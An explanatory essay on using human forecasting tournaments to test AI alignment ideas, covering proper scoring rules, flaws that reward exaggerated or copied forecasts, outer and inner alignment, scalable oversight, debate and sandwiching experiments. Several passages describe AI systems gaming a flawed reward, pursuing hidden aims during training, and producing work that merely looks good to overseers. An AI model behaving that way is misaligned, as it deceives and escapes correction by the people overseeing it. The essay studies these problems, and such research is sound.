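# Human forecasting tournaments as a test ground for AI alignment proposals

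## Forecasting tournaments and the supervision of more capable systems

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Most questions concern world affairs, such as whether a government will fall by a certain date or what a barrel of oil will cost. Psychologists use these tournaments to study judgment, and governments use them to get better predictions. The participants are usually people, though AI systems now enter too. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) pointed out partial similarities between rewarding forecasters well and aligning AI, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers want.

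The case for tournaments starts from the vagueness of ordinary predictions. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues observed in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so it is hard to show that anyone who used the phrase was wrong. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already collected about 29,000 numerical predictions from 284 experts for a 2005 book, and found that the experts had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. But that study was not a competition, and Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part.

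A real competition followed in 2011, when the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, set five research teams against one another. Each team recruited its own forecasters, who answered about 100 questions a year, and sent their forecasts daily to an independent evaluator, according to the US government's case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, won the contest, which ran until 2015. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports that the project had more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions. Good Judgment Open, a public website that grew out of the project, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, now run tournaments that anyone can enter.

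### How a tournament runs

On the public sites, the platform writes the questions, sets the score and pays any prizes; in the IARPA tournament, the intelligence community chose the questions. A usable question is worded precisely enough that people who later read the same news will agree on the answer. For example, one question in the IARPA tournament asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. But Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a tension between spelling out every scenario in advance and asking about the events that matter, and the site deliberately keeps some questions loose, particularly those on military operations.

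Forecasters enter a probability between 0% and 100%, which stands until they change it, and they can do so as news comes in. In the first two years of the IARPA tournament, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range from 2 to 418 (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The project encouraged forecasters to write a rationale for their number but didn't require one, and the resulting data contain 424,764 rationales (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*).

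When the event happens or the deadline passes, the platform announces the resolution, its official decision on how the question turned out. This sometimes takes judgment. Good Judgment Open generally relies on credible media reports, may consult outside experts or void a question when the facts remain unclear, and makes the final decision itself. It also discards forecasts made on or after the day of the event, so that nobody can improve their score by entering 100% after reading the news.

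Forecasters' rewards vary widely. The Good Judgment Project paid everyone who answered enough questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy. Accurate forecasters earned status instead. Leader boards showed the best 10% in each experimental group, and the top 2% of the first year joined elite teams of "superforecasters" in the second. Good Judgment Open ranks forecasters within themed sets of questions called Challenges. Metaculus also offers money. Its Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year for four months at a time, was announced with a prize pool of $5,000. A forecaster's share of a pool is proportional to the square of their summed scores, and anyone whose sum is negative gets nothing, under a method that Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* dates to March 2024.

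### Scoring a probability

The most common score is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Some organisations, including Good Judgment Open, add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a two-outcome question and raises the worst possible score from 1 to 2. The figures below use the single squared difference unless noted otherwise.

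The Brier score encourages honest answers because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, with belief p and report r, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which she can't change. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when r equals p.

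| Report, for a belief of 70% | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | minus infinity |

A scoring rule that looks sensible can easily fail to be proper. For example, a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that 80% on a correct answer scores 0.8, rewards them for overstating their confidence. Metaculus illustrates this with a fair die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who says so scores 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

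The last column of the table shows the logarithmic score, the other widely used proper score and the basis of all the scores on Metaculus. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, and one who gave 0% to the actual outcome would score minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The choice between the two scores need not change a study's findings. When Mellers and colleagues repeated their analysis with the logarithmic rule and a third proper rule, their main effects held up.

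Because questions stay open for weeks, platforms usually average the score over time. Good Judgment Open calculates a Brier score for every day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, and takes the mean. Early forecasts are harder. In the second year of the IARPA tournament, untrained forecasters who worked alone averaged 0.46 (on the doubled scale) for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 for those made in its last week. Superforecasters averaged 0.25 and 0.07.

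Honesty gives the best score on average, but it may well lose on a single question. Suppose an event is 70% likely. A forecaster who exaggerates to 90% beats an honest one seven times in ten by a small margin, and loses by a large margin the other three. If every question were like this and the outcomes were independent, the honest forecaster would need about 84 questions before her average lead reached twice its standard error (the typical size of the luck in that average). This is one reason tournaments ask so many questions. Even if the scoring rule is proper on each question, the contest may not be, because the platform can introduce flaws when it turns scores into rankings and prizes.

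### The crowd as product and as yardstick

The platform's clients usually want an aggregate forecast, a single probability that combines the forecasts of many people. The simplest methods take the mean or the median, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts because their errors partly cancel. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, while Good Judgment Open displays the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts.

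*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Good Judgment Project gave extra weight to forecasters with good track records, then "extremized" the result by pushing it away from 50%, so that an average of 70% might become 90%. Extremizing can improve accuracy, even though a proper score penalises exaggeration, because a plain average is too cautious when forecasters hold different evidence. If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that takes them to 70%, their average is still 70%, but a person who held both pieces should say about 84%. Extremizing brought no benefit where forecasters had already pooled what they knew, as the superforecaster teams had. The project's best aggregation method was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of its daily forecasts, and Tetlock and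 colleagues report that it outperformed the simple average of a control group by 60%.

The crowd also provides a baseline for scoring individual forecasters. A raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a forecaster answered, because anyone can score well on easy ones. A relative score corrects for this by comparing each forecaster with others on the same question. Good Judgment Open takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score and subtracts the crowd's median score on those days. If a forecaster scored 0.04 and the median was 0.16, the difference is −0.12, and a negative difference means the forecaster did better than the crowd. The platform then multiplies this difference by the share of days on which the forecaster had an active forecast, and adds up the results across a Challenge.

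Metaculus' version, the Peer score, is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. Here positive numbers are good. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if others lose.

### Alignment and the limits of supervision

The platform's operators want accurate probabilities, but they can only hand out scores. AI developers are in a similar position. To train a system, a developer lets it produce outputs, assigns each output a number called the reward, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-reward outputs more likely. After enough rounds, the system's behaviour fits the reward closely, but it may not fit what the developer wanted.

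Suppose a developer wants correct answers to medical questions and pays readers to rate the answers. Readers who miss a subtle error may rate a fluent wrong answer above a hesitant right one. Training on these ratings will then favour fluency, even when that makes the answers less accurate. The training procedure has worked as designed, but the reward is at fault because it measured the readers' approval instead of the correctness the developer wanted.

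Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment, a division Sempere and Lawsen take from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment concerns whether a system that fully optimised its objective would do what the developer wanted. The medical example is a failure of outer alignment, because approval doesn't guarantee correctness. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system is pursuing the objective the developer chose, including in situations unlike those it was trained on. A system might earn high rewards throughout training while pursuing another aim that happened to call for the same behaviour, and then act quite differently in other situations.

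Both problems get harder when the system knows more than its supervisor. A supervisor can judge work if she can do the task herself, as a teacher marking sums can, or if she can check the result, as someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can still check a completed grid. For some tasks she can do neither. A manager who cannot program has no direct way to tell whether a large piece of software contains a hidden flaw, and a minister may be unable to judge a long technical argument for one policy over another. In such cases the supervisor can only reward work that looks good to her, so errors she cannot see go unpenalised. A more capable system has more ways of producing work that looks good to her, and her ratings will not reveal the problem because they miss the same errors she does.

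Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising a system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. They are called "scalable" because researchers hope supervision could keep pace as systems become more capable, without the supervisors having to become equally capable.

The staff of a forecasting platform face a mild form of this difficulty every day. When a superforecaster puts the chance of a coup at 30%, the staff usually have no better estimate to compare it with, and they may not be able to tell whether the forecast was careful or careless. But they will learn within a few months whether the coup happened, and the scores from enough such questions will distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones. The manager and the minister may not have this advantage, and the staff lose it too when a question concerns the next century or what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted.

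## The proposal and its premises

Sempere and Lawsen devoted most of their paper to flaws in how forecasting platforms score people and award prizes. Their proposal about AI takes up three hedged sentences at the end. They suggested that tools from machine learning or AI alignment might solve or reduce the platforms' incentive problems. They also suggested that getting useful forecasts from creative people who want prestige and money "might serve as a toy problem or test ground" for researchers who hope to align very powerful AI systems. Since nobody has solved the forecasting problem, researchers might be able to test their abilities on it before they face the harder problem of aligning machines more intelligent than humans.

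A toy problem is a simplified version of a hard problem, which researchers can practise on. Sempere and Lawsen didn't describe an experiment. They pointed out only "partial similarities" and didn't claim that a reward that works on forecasters would work on an AI system. They had already listed many of the flaws in forecasting competitions in a forum post, *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), without drawing the comparison with AI.

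### From society to the forecaster

The comparison rests on a chain of three steps:

1. Society, which has its own goals, sets up a forecasting platform whose goal is to obtain accurate probabilities.
2. The platform chooses a formula, the score, to represent accuracy.
3. Forecasters pursue whatever rewards them, which depends on their own preferences as well as on the score.

Something can go wrong at each step. For example, society may want fewer people to die of Ebola, while the platform's goal is to forecast the deaths accurately. These goals can conflict because a forecast affects how people respond to an outbreak, and the forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one.

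The score may then not reflect what the platform's operators want. If the score ranks forecasters against each other, a forecaster can gain by convincing her rivals of something false, which improves her relative accuracy but makes the platform's overall forecast worse.

At the last step, forecasters may stop caring about the score in the way the platform intended. CSET-Foretell, a forecasting site run by a Georgetown University research centre, asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. One of the site's top forecasters commented that he would get a lot of points if the answer was yes. A no could be confirmed only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his forecasts on the site any more. He therefore had a reason to enter a higher probability than he believed.

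Sempere first described such failures in AI alignment terms in *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* (2020). He called a failure "outer" if forecasters pursued relative accuracy too faithfully when a better objective was available, and "inner" if they did not pursue it faithfully enough. By 2021, Sempere and Lawsen thought it "perhaps" more accurate to call the first two steps a reward specification problem and the last a principal-agent problem. In a reward specification problem, the platform's operators do not get what they wanted even when forecasters optimise the score. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person relies on another whose interests differ, as an employer relies on an employee.

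The proposal uses different terminology because inner alignment concerns the aims a system acquires in training, whereas forecasters already have aims when they join a platform, which only offers them incentives. This makes the platform's task easier in one respect, because it can guess that forecasters want money, status or an interesting hobby and adjust the rewards accordingly. A developer whose system has acquired the wrong aim may not know what that aim is.

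The line between the two problems is not always clear. Sempere and Lawsen discuss the score used by Good Judgment Open, which can reward people for misreporting their beliefs, under principal-agent problems because forecasters no longer report their true probabilities. But a forecaster who exploits that score is pursuing what the platform told her to pursue, so by the logic of the chain the fault lies in the reward specification. The classification matters because it suggests the remedy. Changing the formula fixes a bad reward specification, but it won't help if forecasters care about something other than their score. For example, *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that superforecaster status in the Good Judgment Project brought bragging rights and free travel to a conference. Someone who wants that status cares about beating other people, and about her expected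 score only as a means to that.

### People in place of machines

The idea of testing alignment methods on people is older than the 2021 paper. Irving and Askell, two researchers at OpenAI, made the general case in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They started from a common approach to alignment, in which developers ask people many questions about which answers or actions are better and train a system on the replies. The approach depends on good replies from people, who have biases, limited knowledge and little time. Irving and Askell argued that only experiments could show how much these weaknesses matter and whether a particular method reduces or worsens them.

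At the time, AI systems were not good enough for such experiments. Alignment researchers mostly worked with video games, simple robotics and gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares). The human weaknesses might appear only in realistic tasks, such as a conversation about a contested moral question. So Irving and Askell proposed replacing the machines with people in the planned human-machine interaction and observing what happened. Their main example was debate, an oversight method in which two agents argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge.

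They compared this with "Wizard of Oz" studies in human-computer interaction, where a participant uses what appears to be a working computer system while a hidden person produces its responses. Designers can then learn how people would use a product before building it. Irving and Askell also wanted people to stand in for machines, but openly, which would let social scientists run the experiments without any training in machine learning. The results would only need to narrow down the candidate alignment methods, which researchers could test on AI systems once the systems were ready.

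For an experiment to be useful, the experimenters need to know the right answer, the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to be plausible. The debaters must also know more than the judge, or she could answer the question herself. The experimenters also have to watch for "tells", signs of lying that a person would show and an AI system might not. In a prototype in which two people argued over a photograph that the judge could not see, the judge could have spoiled the game by giving each of them 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This would have been easy for the honest player and hard for the liar, but a machine might well invent details as fast as it could report real ones.

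Forecasting tournaments suit this kind of experiment in some ways, because they supply hundreds of real questions whose answers are unknown at first but can be looked up later. Irving and Askell, however, pointed to the Good Judgment Project as a model for finding and training the human judges. Superforecasters had stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams, and brief training in probability had improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. They suggested that a similar programme might produce "superjudges". Sempere and Lawsen, who do not cite the 2019 paper, put the forecasters in the place of the AI.

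Irving and Askell proposed human debaters partly because AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language, which they now can. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported experiments with an AI model, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less expert group tries to get good answers out of the model, the experts judge how well this worked, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The case for human forecasters now has to rest on what they offer besides language, such as their own motives for winning and their inventiveness in trying to win.

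### What the argument needs

Because Sempere and Lawsen only sketched their proposal, the argument for it has to be reconstructed from its parts. It seems to need five premises:

1. Rewarding forecasters and aligning AI systems are problems with the same structure.
2. Forecasters find inventive ways to raise their rewards, and they know more about a question than the platform does.
3. Outcomes eventually reveal how good the forecasts were.
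4. Failure is cheap.
5. What researchers learn from forecasters also holds for trained systems.

A forecasting platform and an AI developer both reward something measurable in place of what they really want. Sempere and Lawsen liken some of the forecasting flaws to specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the wording of its objective in a way its developers did not intend. A flawed score can affect even forecasters who have no intention of exploiting it. People whose habits happen to suit the score rise to the top of the rankings, and others treat their scores as feedback and learn the wrong lesson. Both processes resemble training more closely than a deliberate response to a prize does. This partly answers the objection that people choose how to respond to incentives, while training shapes an AI system directly.

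The evidence that forecasters are inventive optimisers is mixed. Sempere and Lawsen report that some forecasters spend long, mostly unpaid hours on their forecasts and care deeply about their scores, but that participants on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open disapprove of anyone who pursues accuracy at other people's expense. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen did not consider misleading information an urgent problem in forecasting contests, perhaps because the contests were small. If this norm keeps forecasters from exploiting a flawed reward, a tournament may run smoothly even though the same reward would fail badly with a less scrupulous participant.

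Forecasters usually know more about a question than the platform's staff, but the gap is modest. A staff member who spent a few days reading about a possible coup could usually follow a forecaster's reasoning, but the supervisor of a much more capable AI system might not be able to follow the system's reasoning at all.

Forecasting differs from most other jobs with badly designed bonuses because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. Researchers can try out an oversight method while the answer is unknown, and later use the answer to check whether the method favoured the better forecasts. Irving and Askell explained that experimenters need this check to tell whether their method worked, even though it is missing in the situations that worry alignment researchers. If developers had a reliable source of truth in those situations, they could train a system on it directly. Experiments therefore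 have to use questions whose answers can be checked as substitutes for those whose answers can't, and a method that works on elections may not work on the long-term effects of a policy.

How much harm a bad reward does depends on the tournament. In a small experimental contest, it wastes some prize money and produces distorted forecasts. But as Sempere and Lawsen stress, platforms have published probabilities of nuclear war and of different courses of the coronavirus pandemic, and they want decision-makers to act on these numbers. Such a platform should not test a doubtful reward on its main questions.

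The claim that findings carry over to trained systems is the hardest to establish. Irving and Askell called the corresponding step in their own programme "a hard ask". They thought comparisons might carry over better than absolute results, so one form of debate might still work better than another even if the success rates changed. They also expected failures to be more believable than successes. If alignment gets harder as systems become more capable, a method that fails with people is unlikely to work with advanced machines, but a method that succeeds with people may still fail with them. They worried most that an experiment would lead researchers to accept a method that doesn't work.

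Not every use of forecasters needs all five premises.

| Use | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Repairing a platform with ideas from alignment research | A shared structure. Nothing has to carry over to AI systems. |
| Letting forecasters look for ways to exploit a reward | A shared structure, inventive forecasters, cheap failure, and trained systems that would exploit the reward in similar ways. |
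| Testing a method of supervising people who know more than the supervisor | A real gap in knowledge, outcomes that arrive later, and a method that also works on trained systems. |
| Testing whether researchers can design a good reward | A shared structure, outcomes that arrive later, cheap failure, and design skills that carry over to AI. |

Researchers can find some flaws without forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen found some with algebra and others by simulating tournaments on a computer. Human participants are most useful for discovering exploits that researchers have not thought of.

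### Stand-ins, overseers and designers

A person in one of these experiments can stand in for the AI, oversee it or design its reward. In a tournament, the forecasters stand in for the AI, and the people who choose the scoring rule and prizes design the reward. An overseer would judge the forecasters' work before the outcome is known, for example by reading a forecaster's rationale and deciding how much to trust it. Ordinary tournaments have little need for overseers because forecasts are scored once the question has closed.

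Researchers can learn about AI from experiments with human stand-ins only if people and trained systems respond to a reward in similar ways. Using people as overseers and designers is less of a problem, because people may also fill these roles when the system is a real AI. As Irving and Askell put it, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." But they wanted to know how well judges perform against the best possible debaters. If the human debaters are poor liars, the judge will look more capable than she is, so even a study of overseers depends on the quality of the stand-ins.

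The overseer can be someone other than the platform's staff. In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the overseer was a trusted researcher, and a small crowd of forecasters predicted her judgements. The forecasters did the work that an AI system might one day do to apply her judgement to more questions.

Sempere and Lawsen suggest that the unsolved forecasting problem could test the abilities of alignment researchers. The designer's role matters to this suggestion, which is most persuasive if the problem has remained unsolved because it is difficult. But when Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment Inc, the company behind Good Judgment Open, they learned that it already knew about the flaw in the type of score used on the public site. The company said it had pointed out the flaw to IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants had voted not to correct it. The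 private platform that superforecasters use has a proper score.

In a reply to the 2020 post, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, gave another reason for leaving imperfections alone. He regularly worried that prizes created perverse incentives, but he thought getting people to forecast at all was a "much, much bigger problem" than perfecting their incentives for choosing questions. One of users' most frequent complaints to him was that the Brier score punished misses more than it rewarded hits. His company had discussed a different scoring rule to address this but had not adopted it.

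These accounts suggest that some flaws survived because the people in charge had other priorities, so their survival is weak evidence that the problem is hard. In a fair test of alignment researchers' skill, the researchers would control the reward and have accuracy as their main goal. Such a test would be less realistic, though, because AI developers also have competing priorities and may leave a known flaw in place for similar reasons.

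### Neighbouring ideas and later work

Several other projects that combine forecasting with AI safety are easy to confuse with this one. Some tournaments ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, or when AI systems will reach a certain level of ability. Their organisers want information about AI and use rewards only to get it. Other researchers rank AI models by how well they forecast, which measures the models' abilities but does not test a way of supervising them. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), forecasters, most of them AI models, predict whether further training on a particular dataset will make a model misbehave. In one version, the model predicts its own behaviour. These forecasts are about misalignment, whereas Sempere and Lawsen were interested in the alignment of the forecasters.

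*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) comes closer. It applies methods for governing people to AI, starting from a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker that models offenders as rationally weighing their gains against the risk of punishment. In the 2026 paper, an AI system called the "solver" does a task, and an "auditor" decides whether to inspect its work. The auditor also needs a reason to do its job, so the method sets both rewards together. This resembles Sempere and Lawsen's hope that work on human incentives could help with AI, but the ideas come from the economics of law enforcement and involve no forecasting tournament.

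Few people seem to have taken up the 2021 proposal. Juan Gil, a visiting fellow at Rethink Priorities in the summer of 2021, referred readers to existing work on the alignment of forecasting platforms in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. But he was writing about how the wording of a question can misdirect forecasters' efforts, which is a problem for forecasting rather than AI alignment. Researchers who evaluate AI models as forecasters have also cited Sempere and Lawsen, for the problems they identified in forecasting contests. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that tests an alignment method on tournament forecasters in response to their paper. The available evidence comes from people who studied scoring rules, prizes and debate for other reasons.

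## Scores that reward the wrong forecast

Forecasters who care only about their scores can still produce bad forecasts if the scoring rule is flawed. Public forecasting sites have used rules that reward people for overstating the chance of an event, skipping questions they could have answered well, or repeating what the crowd already thinks. A badly worded question can also mislead forecasters, but it needs a different remedy. Gil gives the example of a question about a North Korean missile launch. The launch took place, but the question resolved as "no" because its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to confirm it.

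### Questions that close early

On Good Judgment Open, a question about whether something will happen "before" or "by" a certain date generally closes when it happens, or at the deadline if it doesn't. A forecaster's score on the question is her average daily Brier score minus the crowd's, multiplied by her participation rate (the share of possible days on which she had an active forecast). Sempere and Lawsen showed that this combination is not a proper scoring rule, even though the Brier score is.

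The problem arises because only the days a question is open count as possible days. If a question scheduled for 100 days closes after ten because the event happened, a forecaster who was active throughout gets a participation rate of 100%, not 10%, and her forecasts from those ten days make up her whole score. If the event had not happened, they would have made up only a tenth of it. An error in those forecasts therefore counts ten times as much if they were too low as it does if they were too high.

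Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. A forecaster who knows this enters some probability p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, her Brier score is (1 − p)². If it does not, she scores p² for two weeks and 0 for the other 50, so her average is (2/52)p². Her expected score is

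0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

A lower score is better. Raising p shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the best report balances the two effects, where 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.9 × (2/52) × p. That gives p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't change the best report, because she can't affect that score.

| Report for the first two weeks | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score | Expected score under the repaired rule |
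|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.010 |
| 74% | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Under the flawed rule, even a forecaster who claims certainty scores better than an honest one. The last column shows the fix, which I describe below.

In general, let t be the true probability and w the share of the full period that the early forecast covers. The expected score is t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)wp², and the best report is

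p* = t / (t + (1 − t)w)

Under the flawed rule, the best report is the honest odds multiplied by 1/w. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Two weeks are 1/26 of a year, so the best report has odds of 26 to 9, or 74%.

Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme case, in which a forecaster believes an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question. They put the best report at 99.86%, but their formula gives about 88%. They seem to have entered the belief as 1 instead of 0.01. For 99.86% to be the best report, the question would have to run for about 198 years. Their broader claim still holds, since the best report for any belief above zero approaches 100% as the early period shrinks.

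Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score would not help. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that a proper score stops being proper when it is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. The best strategy is then to multiply each outcome's true probability by its weight and rescale the results to add up to one. With a weight of 1 for "yes" and w for "no", this gives the formula above. The paper focuses on public attention, which gives extra weight to disasters. In its simulation, a forecaster who always predicted far too high had about ten times the squared error of a perfect forecaster, but scored better when only the highest 5% of outcomes were counted.

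The direction of the distortion depends on the question's wording. If a question asks whether a prime minister will stay in office all year, it can resolve early only as "no", so the flawed rule rewards forecasts that are too low. The distortion is larger when more of the risk comes early, as in a crisis, when governments most need honest forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen imagine a platform that asked, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, whether there would be a nuclear exchange in the next two years. A forecaster who saw a 5% chance of an exchange during the 13-day crisis and none afterwards would have got her best expected score by reporting about 75%.

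### Counting every scheduled day

The repair is to divide by the number of days the question was scheduled to run instead of the number it actually ran. If a one-year question closes after two weeks, the forecaster's score for those weeks then counts for 2/52, as it would have if the event had not happened. Her expected score becomes

(2/52) × [0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p²]

The expression in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest at a forecast of 10%. The repaired rule treats each day as a separate question whose weight the platform fixes in advance, so the outcome no longer affects how much a forecast counts.

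Metaculus was using this repair in August 2026. It averages the Peer score and the Baseline score (which compares a forecast with chance) each over the full scheduled period, counting the days after an early resolution as zeros. Metaculus calls this "score truncation", although Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the flaw.

The drawback of this repair is that someone who correctly gave a high probability to an event that happened in the second week of a year-long question earns very few points for it. This surprised so many new users that Metaculus added an explanation to its FAQ.

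A platform could get much the same effect by rewording its questions. If a question asks about the situation "as of" a certain date, Good Judgment Open generally keeps it open until the deadline, so the number of scored days is fixed whatever happens. But forecasters have to update their forecasts after the news has made the answer clear, and those who forget lose points for inattention rather than poor judgment.

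### Questions worth skipping

Even a scoring rule that gives honest forecasts the best expected score on every question can discourage people from answering. Suppose a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier scores, and one forecaster has an average of 0.09 over ten questions. An eleventh question asks about an event that she knows has exactly a 30% chance of happening. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which would worsen her average to about 0.10. She would do better to skip the question, even though nobody could give the platform a better forecast.

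Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster whose average score equals p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p. Since 0.09 is 0.1 × 0.9, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should answer only when the probability is below 10% or above 90%. If she reports anything between 30% and 70%, her average will get worse whatever happens. Scoring by average therefore gives good forecasters a reason to avoid the most uncertain questions.

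Comparing each forecast with the crowd's doesn't remove the problem if the platform still takes an average. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows for certain that it won't happen. If she reports 0%, she beats the crowd by only 0.005 on Good Judgment Open's doubled scale. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters there tend to beat the crowd by 0.05 or more per question, so even a perfect forecast on this question would lower their average. The forum post *Scoring Rules* says that such a score encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than the community.

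Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them solves this problem, because even a small expected gain over the crowd then raises a forecaster's total. Good Judgment Open does this in its Challenges and gives a score of 0 for skipped questions. A platform could also require everyone to answer every question. Or it could enter the crowd's median for anyone who doesn't answer, which would penalise forecasters for leaving a bad crowd forecast uncorrected. Sempere and Lawsen point out that this last option would not reward the people who forecast first. They also accept that some selection of questions may be useful, since it can direct forecasters' attention to those where they have something to add.

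### Copying the crowd

When a platform adds up relative scores, a forecaster may gain by answering questions she knows nothing about. Suppose three people have forecast 10%, 20% and 60%, and the platform compares each newcomer's Brier score with the average of those three people's scores. A newcomer can enter the mean forecast, 30%, and score better than that average whether or not the event happens.

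| | Average score of the three | Newcomer's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.537 | 0.490 | −0.047 |
| The event does not happen | 0.137 | 0.090 | −0.047 |

Sempere and Lawsen prove that a forecaster who copies the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the average forecaster, and strictly better whenever people disagree. The gain equals the variance of the forecasts whichever way the question resolves, so copying helps most on the most disputed questions.

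The proof compares the newcomer's score with the average of other people's scores, but Good Judgment Open's published rule uses the median score, which removes the sure gain. In the example, the median forecaster said 20%. A newcomer who copies the 30% mean beats that person's score by 0.15 if the event happens but does worse by 0.05 if it doesn't. A newcomer who copies the 20% gets the same score as the median forecaster either way. Copying the displayed consensus may still give newcomers an advantage on average, because it draws on the most recent 40% of forecasts, while the median score includes older ones.

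Metaculus's Peer score compares each forecaster with the average of everyone else's scores, and Metaculus acknowledges that its community prediction earns a positive Peer score on average. Many of its tournament questions therefore hide the community prediction for an initial period, and some give that period extra weight. A forecaster who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and was then among the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who always entered the community median could reach the top 100 within a few months under the points system Metaculus used until late 2023.

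Copying does the most harm when news arrives. Suppose 30 informed forecasters and 70 copiers are all at 40%, and the informed forecasters then move to 80%. The mean rises only to 52%, and an unweighted median stays at 40% until copiers update their forecasts. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as both sites do, reduces this delay. But Sempere and Lawsen note that newcomers who start from the crowd's number and adjust it slightly may improve the aggregate, and that they get a lot of practice.

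### The vote against the repair

According to Good Judgment Inc, the other participants in the IARPA tournament voted not to correct the early-closing flaw. The company also referred Sempere and Lawsen to an unpublished paper by Karvetski, Minto and Twardy on the proper scoring of questions that can stop early.

The account of the vote is one party's recollection, and it includes no reasons. There are several possible reasons. Changing the rule in the middle of a contest would have changed the standings and made results harder to compare across years. Teams that had tuned their methods to the old rule might have fallen in the rankings. The repaired rule also looks unfair at first, as Metaculus users keep finding.

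The repair changes only one denominator, but the people whose scores it would affect had to agree to it. An AI company doesn't need a model's consent to change its reward, so this obstacle has no direct counterpart in training. It is more likely to matter when rival companies have to agree on a common test.

Good Judgment's public site seems to have kept the flawed rule. Its FAQ, last updated in August 2023 and still posted in December 2025, describes the same Relative Brier Score. There is no sign of a change in 2026.

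### Extremizing under a flawed rule

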